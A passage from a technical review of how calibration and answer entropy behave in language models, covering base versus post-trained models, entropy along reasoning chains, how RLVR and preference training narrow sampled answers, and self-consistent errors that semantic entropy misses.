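where m is the multiplier (0.64 in this case) and g is the probability that a response continuing with that token will end in the top class. For the capital of France, g is easy to work out, since it is close to 1 after "Paris" and close to 0 after "Rome". For a problem that takes several steps, the model would have to judge from the opening words of a solution how likely that solution is to reach the most common answer. It usually can't do this without working through the problem. Only the link between calibration and loss has a full proof. For the other steps, Nakkiran and colleagues offer proofs of weaker statements and experimental evidence.

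The theory leads to three predictions:

1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
2. Post-training that optimises something other than next-token loss, such as a reward, can break this calibration.
3. Chain of thought can break it even in a base model, because the model can't predict its answer before it reasons.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had made versions of these predictions. Their test was unusually broad, with over 650 evaluations of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. They used two maths sets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they showed the model five examples in the desired style, then drew 50 responses at temperature 1. The styles were a word or phrase, a full sentence, and, for maths only, a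 chain of thought.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, but their calibration was considerably worse when they reasoned first. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned. The models and problems were the same in both cases, so the difficulty of maths can't explain the difference.

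The base models became underconfident, which may be surprising. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. If the right answer has 60% of the samples on every question and the rest are scattered, the majority answer has 60% confidence and 100% accuracy. This is also why a majority vote improves accuracy. The underconfidence applies only to the majority answer, though. A single response is right 60% of the time, so 60% is the correct confidence for someone who reads just one.

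To test the mechanism itself, Nakkiran and colleagues checked whether models could learn to predict their own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained it to go straight from a GSM8K question to the final answers that the original model had given in its 50 samples, whether or not these were right. They measured its success by

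gap = prediction loss − H(A | Q).

Answer entropy is the lowest loss any predictor of the model's answers could achieve, so a gap of zero would mean the adapter had learned the model's answer distribution perfectly.

Across the 15 combinations of five models and three response styles, a larger gap tended to go with worse calibration. The chain-of-thought results had large gaps and large calibration errors, as predicted, but on their own they would mostly repeat the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more informative, because they also had a large gap and poor calibration even though the model didn't reason. This is only one case, from one family of models on one benchmark, so it is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism.

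The evidence on reasoning models is thinner still. The appendix lists no dedicated reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. It includes the post-trained Qwen3 models, which can write long traces in a thinking mode, but the paper doesn't mention using that mode, and its prompts were for short worked solutions. The cleanest test of the second prediction compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. None of the three was trained with RLVR, so the comparison can't show how RLVR affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues first attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in their abstract, but in the 2026 conference version they refer more generally to "instruction-tuning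 procedures".

A model can sometimes predict its answer before it reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that forecasts events by making it answer with an empty reasoning section. The model was about as confident as it was with full reasoning, and reasoning improved its results by only 1.9 percentage points. The paper concludes that the model had largely chosen its answer before the reasoning began. Forecasting may be closer to recalling a fact than to solving a maths problem, where each step depends on the result of the last.

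Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make the majority share or answer entropy worse at finding errors, because AUROC depends only on how they rank the answers. If every right majority answer has a 60% share and every wrong one has 30%, the AUROC is 1 even though neither share matches the accuracy. Converting each share into the accuracy observed at that share would fix the calibration without changing the order. But the conversion might not work on other questions. In Nakkiran and colleagues' results, post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

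### How the entropy falls within a chain

Answer entropy can also be tracked through a single trace, by asking after each step how uncertain the final answer still is. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether the path of this entropy predicts a correct answer. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems and had three steps:

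1. Generate one chain of thought per problem at a temperature of 0.1 and divide it into steps, of which there were about five on average.
2. After each step, sample five completions at a temperature of 0.7 and compute the entropy of their final answers.
3. Call the chain "monotone" if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

Of the 300 chains, 221 were monotone. These gave 152 right answers and 69 wrong ones, while the other 79 chains gave 37 right and 42 wrong. The odds of a right answer were 2.5 times as high for monotone chains. The total fall in entropy from first step to last was not significantly correlated with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The average fall was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68 nats) than for right ones (0.59 nats).

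Zhao suggests that some chains converge quickly on a wrong answer, which produces a large fall in entropy. Another likely reason is that entropy has little room to fall on easy questions. If all five completions already agree after the first step, the entropy starts at zero and can't fall, but the answer is probably right.

Zhao repeated the test on all of GSM8K, on MATH-500 and with a second model. The odds ratios below for the two larger Qwen runs are calculated from the reported accuracies.

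| Model and questions | Chains | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other chains | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K sample | 300 | 68.8% | 46.8% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.2% | 81.7% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 500 | 63.7% | 30.4% | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K sample | 300 | 72.3% | 37.6% | 4.3 |

On MATH-500, accuracy also fell as the number of rises increased, from 63.7% with none to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. Longer chains have more chances for a rise and may belong to harder problems, but in the main experiment the relationship remained after Zhao adjusted for chain length.

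The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is less certain. Qwen was right on 63% of the 300 problems in the main experiment and on about 90% of the full benchmark. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, so something in the set-up probably changed between the runs. Three further runs of 300 problems with different random seeds gave accuracy gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in the main experiment.

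One of the robustness checks is also weaker than it looks. Zhao found the same gap for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats. But the entropy of five answers can take only seven values, and the closest two are 0.105 nats apart, so varying the tolerance within that range could hardly have changed the result. With so few completions, a single stray answer can also make a monotone chain non-monotone.

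Monotonicity alone is a weak way to detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.591 in the main experiment. Checking agreement between three complete responses worked slightly better and used fewer tokens. When Zhao kept the 73.7% of problems that each method ranked as most reliable, accuracy was 70.6% using agreement, at 831 tokens per problem, and 68.8% using monotonicity, at around 1,500.

Both of Zhao's models are ordinary instruction-tuned models with short chains, and a rise in entropy may mean something different in a reasoning model. In the gpt-oss-20b traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, the model often made one or more confident guesses before reaching a different final answer. Entropy could easily rise each time the model abandons a guess, including when it is correcting a mistake.

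## Does reinforcement learning make the sampled answers less diverse?

Reinforcement learning usually makes sampled answers to maths problems less diverse. Researchers who sampled models' answers before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) found lower answer entropy afterwards in nearly every comparison, sometimes less than half the original value. Part of this fall comes from improved accuracy. If a model goes from 50% right to 90% right on a question, its samples have to agree more. But if training also makes the samples agree on questions the model gets wrong, low entropy becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

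### Why rewarding correct answers concentrates them

RLVR maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write q for the starting model's distribution over responses, π for the trained model's, and R for the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, training maximises

average of R under π − (1/β) · KL(π, q).

The price of drifting is 1/β, so a large β lets the model move a long way from q. (In the *Tulu 3* formula, β was the price itself.) Now define a new distribution π* = q · exp(βR) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in turns the objective into

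(1/β) · [log Z − KL(π, π*)].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probabilities of correct responses by exp(β), leaves those of wrong responses unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. All responses with the same final answer get the same reward, so the same rule applies to the probabilities of the final answers.

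Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 2, the right answer's weight becomes 0.5 × 7.39 ≈ 3.69, and the total weight is about 4.19. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.45 nats.

Entropy can also rise under this rule. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 10% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If β = log 9, the two answers become equally likely and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. A second round of the same size would bring the right answer to 90% and the entropy back to 0.33. So if real training followed the formula, samples on hard questions would disagree more at first and then less.

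The formula is an idealisation because it treats each question separately, whereas real training adjusts one set of weights using thousands of questions. It also doesn't cover questions outside the training set, where no reward marks the right answer. On those, the model can only apply habits it learned elsewhere, which might be better reasoning or a tendency to favour whichever answer is already most probable. If the right answer in the example had been the one with probability 0.3, boosting the leading answer would have cut the right answer's probability to 0.07, and the entropy would still have ended at 0.45. Measurement is needed to find out how often each of these happens.

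### Answer entropy before and after RLVR

Wu and colleagues compared five RLVR models with the models they started from. They drew 32 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6, so answer entropy could be at most ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Four started from DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The fifth, DAPO-32B, started from an ordinary base model. Each cell gives the average answer entropy before and after RLVR, in nats.

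| Models | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | All five | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 2.15 → 1.24 | 0.91 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.18 | 1.65 → 0.90 | 1.33 → 0.63 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 1.47 → 0.96 | 0.36 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.11 | 0.96 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.53 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 1.47 → 0.97 | 0.36 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 0.37 → 0.16 |
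| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 1.01 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 2.37 → 1.12 | 1.32 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 0.26 | 2.27 → 0.96 | 1.41 → 0.63 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

Answer entropy fell and accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons, and larger drops in entropy often came with larger gains in accuracy. On AMC 2023, DAPO-32B's entropy fell almost to zero as its accuracy rose from 55% to 93%, which is a good outcome. The Minerva results are less reassuring. AceReason-14B was right on 47.2% of responses, compared with 46.4% for its starting model, yet its answer entropy was 19% lower. Skywork-OR1's accuracy rose by 0.7 points and its entropy fell by 17%. Because accuracy improved so little, much of the extra agreement was probably on wrong answers.

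Unfinished responses could explain some of the fall in entropy, because Wu and colleagues counted them all as the same answer, "NA". On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-1.5B used over 16,000 tokens per response, about half the limit, and ProRL used fewer than 8,000, so ProRL probably reached the limit less often. But Skywork-OR1's entropy fell even though its responses got longer on every benchmark.

The last column of the table shows that token entropy is no substitute for answer entropy. Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B while their answers became more concentrated. On all five benchmarks, Skywork-OR1 has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but higher answer entropy. High token entropy during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the final answers still vary.

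Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied how the fall in answer entropy depends on question difficulty. They compared two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR on the MATH training problems. They drew 256 responses per question, grouped identical final answers, and sorted the questions by how often the starting model had been right. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the starting model never or almost never solved. They plot this result without giving figures, so the size of the fall is hard to judge.

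The idealised formula does not predict a fall on those hard questions. Kim and colleagues studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every response is wrong, none is better than average, so the question has no effect on the model. The extra agreement on questions the model almost never solves must therefore come mostly from training on other questions.

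At least one study found an exception to the general fall in answer diversity. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, trained two models on MATH and measured answer entropy from 256 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. One of their values is higher than ln 256, the maximum in nats, so the unit is probably bits. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, adjusts the probability of whole responses instead of single tokens. The versions marked "N" learn only from responses that score below their group's average.

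| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RLVR | 2.56 | 4.26 | 4.90 |
| – after GRPO | 1.67 | 3.69 | 4.92 |
| – after GRPO-N | 1.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 |
| – after GSPO | 1.64 | 3.48 | 4.88 |
| – after GSPO-N | 1.70 | 3.71 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before RLVR | 3.94 | 5.33 | 6.06 |
| – after GRPO | 2.51 | 2.89 | 3.69 |
| – after GRPO-N | 2.63 | 3.04 | 4.37 |

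The Qwen model's answers to AIME 2025 were as scattered after GRPO training as before. Their entropy was 4.9 bits, the same as for about 30 equally common answers. Only 6% of its responses were correct before training and 9% after. The problems were so far beyond the model that it kept guessing, and high entropy was still a reasonable sign that its answers were likely to be wrong.

The Llama model behaved very differently on the same problems. GRPO raised its accuracy only from 0.4% to 0.6%, so over 99% of its answers were wrong both before and after training. But its entropy fell from 6.06 to 3.69 bits, equivalent to a drop from 67 equally common answers to 13. Yao and colleagues put unfinished and invalid responses into one group, so a rise in those could account for some of the change. Apart from that, this is a clear case of training that makes a model's wrong answers agree more without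 making it noticeably more accurate.

### Does the extra agreement favour right answers?

On average it does. Kim and colleagues report the following results on the 500 test problems:

| Model | Single response right | Majority of 256 right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60.6% → 74.2% | 72.0% → 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.9% → 63.6% | 76.5% → 79.5% |

Majority-vote accuracy improved in both models after RLVR. Strengthening the leading answer to each question would not change the majority vote, so on some questions a right answer must have overtaken a wrong one. But in the larger model, single-response accuracy rose by almost three times as many points as majority-vote accuracy. Most of that model's single-response gain is therefore consistent with the model more often giving the answer that already led.

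Training affected easier and harder questions differently, which the average does not show. Of the 78 test questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, 83% rose above 128 correct attempts after training. Of the questions it had solved one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% dropped to no correct answers.

GRPO's group comparison explains much of this. Suppose training draws eight responses per question. If the model is right 2 times in 256, there is a 94% chance that all eight are wrong and the question has no influence on the update. If it is right 96 times in 256, that chance is only 2%. Most of the update therefore comes from questions of medium difficulty, and what the model learns from them also affects its answers to hard ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that on harder questions, models often become more consistent in giving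 incorrect responses. They tested only small models and only maths, so stronger models may be affected less.

RLVR therefore changes the mix of questions with low answer entropy. Many are questions the model has learned to solve, but others are hard questions on which its wrong answers used to be scattered and are now similar. None of these before-and-after comparisons report entropy separately for right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether entropy became better or worse at distinguishing them.

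### How rare approaches disappear

In the idealised formula, every correct response gains by the same factor. Two correct ways of solving a problem would keep their relative frequency, however long training went on. Real training doesn't work like this, and Yao and colleagues' analysis shows why. They consider the simple case of choosing one option v from a list. Write A(v) for the option's advantage (how much better its reward is than average). The expected change in the option's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, is

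η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)],

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the other options. The important part is the factor π(v) at the front. An option that the model rarely picks hardly changes, however good it is.

A model might solve a problem with one correct approach 60% of the time, use another correct approach 10% of the time, and use a wrong approach the remaining 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct approaches have an advantage of 0.3. The expected change in score is 0.18η for the common correct approach, 0.03η for the rare one and −0.21η for the wrong one. The common approach's score therefore rises more than the rare one's, although both earn the same reward.

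Yao and colleagues argue that this is only the first stage. Once the common option's probability is close to 100%, its score nearly stops growing. If the rare option has a higher reward, occasional samples of it can then raise its probability and lower the common option's. On this view, researchers who see RLVR narrowing a model have stopped training too early. The supporting evidence is a simulation with three or four options. The second stage does appear there, but it requires the rare option to have a higher reward than the common one. When every right answer earns a reward of 1, a rare correct approach earns no more than a common one.

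Longer training hasn't removed the problem in practice. ProRL is an unusually long RLVR run that periodically resets its reference model to keep the model exploring. Wu and colleagues compared the second version of ProRL with its starting model on 3,404 questions in maths, science, coding and other subjects, with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Only nine of the 48 were maths questions. Every trained model they tested lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained.

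These counts concern very rare answers and have little direct bearing on answer entropy. If a model never gives the right answer in 8,192 attempts, its true chance of doing so is below 0.04%, with 95% confidence. An answer that rare would almost never appear among ten samples. The entropy changes instead when training removes answers that used to appear in a tenth or a third of the samples.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied where in the reasoning variety is lost. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 make 24. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could count exactly how many a model finds. They followed one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model through training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and another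 through training with GRPO.

In the PPO run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5% between steps 50 and 275, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. In the GRPO run, accuracy rose from 12% to 43% and the share of solutions found fell from 47% to 27%. The share also fell by about half on puzzles that the model solved throughout, so the decline can't be explained only by harder puzzles becoming unsolvable.

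Zhou and Li then separated choosing an approach from carrying it out. They defined an approach by its first number and operation, such as "4 ×". They scored the same texts with early and late versions of the PPO model and found that the opening had become less likely by 4.50 nats per token and the rest by only 0.28. When they wrote the opening of a neglected approach for the trained model and let it continue, its success rate with that approach rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. An early version given the same openings succeeded only 11.3% of the time, so training had made the model better at finishing an approach that it almost never started.

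The lost approaches may not all have been reliable, however. Even with the opening supplied, the model failed about four times in five, and in the GRPO model the opening only raised success from 10.4% to 18.8%. Zhou and Li found that on longer maths problems, carrying out the approach becomes a second obstacle. But RLVR also reduced the variety of first calculations on six maths benchmarks in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the narrowing at the start isn't limited to Countdown.

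This matters for answer entropy because the uncertainty is often about which approach to take. In the ambiguous word problem from the previous section, two readings led to 12 and 18 equally often. If training makes the model start with the first reading nearly every time, the answer entropy falls from 0.69 to almost zero. The samples then no longer reflect the ambiguity, even though the problem is unchanged and the model could still work through the second reading if prompted to start with it.

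### Preference training is a separate cause

Most released models have also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of responses that people or another model rate higher. This can also reduce variety, and studies of chat models often don't separate its effect from that of RLVR.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the study that deals most directly with semantic entropy. Liu sampled ten short answers at a temperature of 1 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the released version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% for its base model. The released model averaged 3.6 groups and a semantic entropy of 0.83 nats, while the base model averaged 9.3 groups and 2.16 nats.

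These figures depend heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. The main method merges two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, which measures wording more than meaning. On the same 200 questions, three entailment models put all ten of the released model's answers in one group only 6% to 9% of the time. On the full set of 790 questions, letter pairs gave 40% and embeddings gave 79%. The figure also depends on answer length, falling from 32% to 8% on 50 questions when the limit was raised from 40 to 200 tokens per answer. Liu takes the higher embedding figure as a sign that the main method understates the problem, but the entailment results suggest that it overstates it. The comparison between the released model and its base used only letter pairs, so some of the difference could come from the base model's more varied wording. The gap of 28.5% against 1.0% is large enough that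 some loss of variety is likely, but the size of that loss is very uncertain.

Qwen's developers haven't published the intermediate versions of Qwen3-14B, so Liu looked for the responsible stage of training in two other model families, again sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions.

| Stage | Zephyr (from Mistral-7B): one group | Zephyr: average groups | Tulu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B): one group | Tulu 3: average groups |
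|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After imitating example responses | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After preference training (and RLVR in Tulu 3) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that Direct Preference Optimization, the preference method in both families, drives the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In Zephyr, 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions, and the average number of groups fell about as much during imitation as during preference training.

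Tulu 3 lost almost no diversity even though its training included RLVR, so a model can go through both preference training and RLVR and still give varied answers to factual questions. This doesn't contradict the maths results, because Tulu 3's RLVR rewarded correct maths and following checkable instructions, and Liu tested neither. Liu also had no version of the model from between preference training and RLVR, so the small rise in the number of groups can't be attributed to either stage.

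Other released models varied just as much. All ten answers fell in one group on 5.5% of questions for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Liu advises measuring this percentage for each model before trusting semantic entropy, which seems right whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Can training preserve variety?

Several training methods preserve more variety than standard RLVR, although researchers have mostly judged them by how many problems a model can solve given many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked solutions and another with DAPO, an RLVR method, using the same maths problems for both. With 256 attempts per question, the imitation model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four of them. On Minerva, the DAPO model was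 ahead with one attempt (41% against 36%) but well behind with 256 (55% against 67%).

A model trained to imitate another model's solutions can still lose rare correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions, using only problems that the smaller model could already solve at least occasionally. It had solved 18 test questions one to four times in 256 attempts, and after training, the number of correct attempts fell to zero on seven of them, more than under RLVR. The number fell to zero on only two of the 18 with DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned from 800,000 responses. Kim and colleagues think the larger set helped because it contained new knowledge. If so, whether training adds new knowledge matters more than whether it uses rewards.

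Zhou and Li recovered some of the lost variety after training. Blending some of the final model's later layers with the same layers from step 50 increased the share of Countdown solutions the model found by 37%, without reducing its accuracy on a single attempt. Asking for a different method in the prompt didn't help, and a higher temperature reduced accuracy. They also found that OLMo-3, an open model trained with imitation, then preference training, then RLVR, became more accurate while keeping the variety of its first calculations.

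Yao and colleagues' GRPO-N lowers the probability of worse-than-average responses and never directly raises that of better ones. The removed probability goes to all the other options in proportion to their current probabilities, so the method doesn't single out any one correct response. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model trained this way solved 67% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 47% after ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, both versions solved about 72%, down from the starting model's 88%.

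GRPO-N preserved token entropy much better than answer entropy. On AMC 2023, ordinary GRPO cut the Qwen model's token entropy from 0.118 to 0.063, while GRPO-N kept it at 0.124. But answer entropy fell from 2.56 bits to 1.67 with GRPO and 1.74 with GRPO-N. The exception was Llama on AIME 2025, where answer entropy was 4.37 bits after GRPO-N and 3.69 after GRPO.

More variety doesn't necessarily help detect errors, either. If a model gave scattered answers to questions it could solve, its entropy would be high but useless as a sign of uncertainty. The answers need to stay varied on the questions the model gets wrong, and none of these studies trained or tested for that.

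### When agreement itself is the reward

Some methods use agreement between samples as the training signal, so they can train on questions without an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples many responses to a question, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the responses that match it. EMPO groups the responses by meaning and rewards each one according to its group's share of the responses, so it directly trains the model to lower its semantic entropy. With answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward under EMPO is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The average reaches its maximum of 1 when every response gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

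This can improve a model because the most common answer is right more often than a typical single response. Before any RLVR, Kim and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model was right on 55% of single responses and 76% of majority votes. If it learned to give its majority answer every time, it would score 76% with a single response. It would still be wrong wherever the majority was wrong, and it would give those wrong answers as consistently as its right ones.

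This makes answer entropy a worse error signal, at least on questions similar to the training questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. On another question, its answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the most likely one is wrong. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.03, so the measure ranks the questions correctly. Now apply the sharpening formula, treating the most common answer to each question as the "correct" one. With β = 2, the entropies fall to about 0.08 and 0.45, and the ranking stays the same. With β = 8, the most common answer has over 99.9% of the probability on both questions. The second question still has slightly higher entropy, but on each question ten samples would all agree more than 99% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero.

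Agreement training lacks the outside check that works against this in ordinary RLVR, where a wrong majority answer to a training question earns no reward. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* trains only on majority answers with low entropy, which reduces the risk of teaching a wrong answer but does not reduce the loss of signal when a confident answer is wrong.

SEED-GRPO uses semantic entropy more cautiously. It still rewards answers that match an answer key, but it makes smaller updates on questions where the sampled answers have high entropy, on the reasoning that the model is less sure of the answer. In the idealised formula, this resembles using a smaller β for uncertain questions. With β = 1 instead of 2, the first example in this section would end with an entropy of 0.76 instead of 0.45. The method might therefore leave more disagreement among the sampled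 answers to difficult questions than ordinary GRPO, which would help error detection if the model still gets many of those questions wrong. However, the model also learns less from them.

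## What happens when every sample gives the same wrong answer?

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. The entropy is then zero, just as it is when every sample gives the right answer. Because zero is the lowest possible entropy, any threshold that flagged these errors would flag every other answer too. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more common by making samples agree on questions the model gets wrong. The larger their share of a model's errors, the less useful answer entropy is as a warning sign.

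### The ceiling on AUROC

Suppose that a share c of a model's right answers and a share w of its wrong answers have zero entropy. With probability 1 − w, a random wrong answer has an entropy above zero, and at best it then always scores higher than a random right one. With probability w, its entropy is zero. In that case it ties if the right answer also has zero entropy, which happens with probability c and counts as half a success. Otherwise it loses. Therefore

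AUROC ≤ (1 − w) + w · c/2 = 1 − w + cw/2.

If c is 0.95, raising w from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from about 0.95 to 0.79. The majority share has the same ceiling, since every unanimous answer has a share of 1.

Average entropy is a poor guide to this ceiling because it mixes right and wrong answers. If training made a model more consistent only on questions it gets right, average entropy would fall, but c would increase and the ceiling would rise slightly. The ceiling depends most on w, the share of errors that are unanimous.

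The ceiling can fall even while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, four of them unanimously. After more training it gets only ten wrong, but the same four unanimous errors remain. Then w rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and, with c at 0.95, the ceiling drops to 0.79, although the number of undetectable errors hasn't changed. Someone who trusts every unanimous answer is better off after the training, because the share of those answers that are wrong falls from four in 61 to four in about 90.

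Studies rarely report w. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' work, notes that earlier research showed that consistent errors exist but did not measure what fraction of all errors fall among the high-agreement answers.

### Short factual questions

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same according to an entailment model. As the models got larger, the number of other errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As in the example above, w therefore rises with model size.

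They then tested how well several methods detect each type of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The errors in one test set were all self-consistent, while the same number of errors in the other all varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

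| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between samples and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. The ceiling predicts scores below 0.5 for self-consistent errors, because if every error has zero entropy, w is 1 and the AUROC is exactly c/2, which can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight scores are slightly higher, probably because the entropy came from a separate draw of ten samples, which won't always agree.

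The low temperature makes these errors more common than they would be at temperature 1. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.8 at temperature 1, all 15 samples will give that answer 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of that answer rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples give it 40% of the time. The models are also ordinary instruction-tuned models from before 2025, and the questions need only short answers, so the counts can't be carried over to reasoning models.

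Questions that invite a popular misconception are a particularly hard case. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA and found an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. That is barely better than chance, as one would expect if the models have learned the misconceptions and repeat them. But the entropy was computed from only five samples, which often miss a model's rarer answers, so more samples would probably have revealed some disagreement. In addition, two of the four models were versions of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

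### Reasoning models on maths and science

Direct counts of unanimous errors in reasoning models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which compares Qwen3 models' answers with and without a long reasoning trace, keeping the weights and everything else the same. This isolates the effect of writing the trace, but not the effect of reinforcement learning, which had already shaped the weights in both conditions.

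Althoubi drew eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, this is

Σ n(a) · (n(a) − 1) / [n · (n − 1)].

For example, if five samples are wrong, four with the answer 18 and one with the answer 15, the result is 12/20, or 0.6. The table shows the average of this measure with reasoning off and on, next to the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. AMC is a school maths competition, like AIME. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options per question.

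| Benchmark | Wrong answers coincide, 8B | Wrong answers coincide, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
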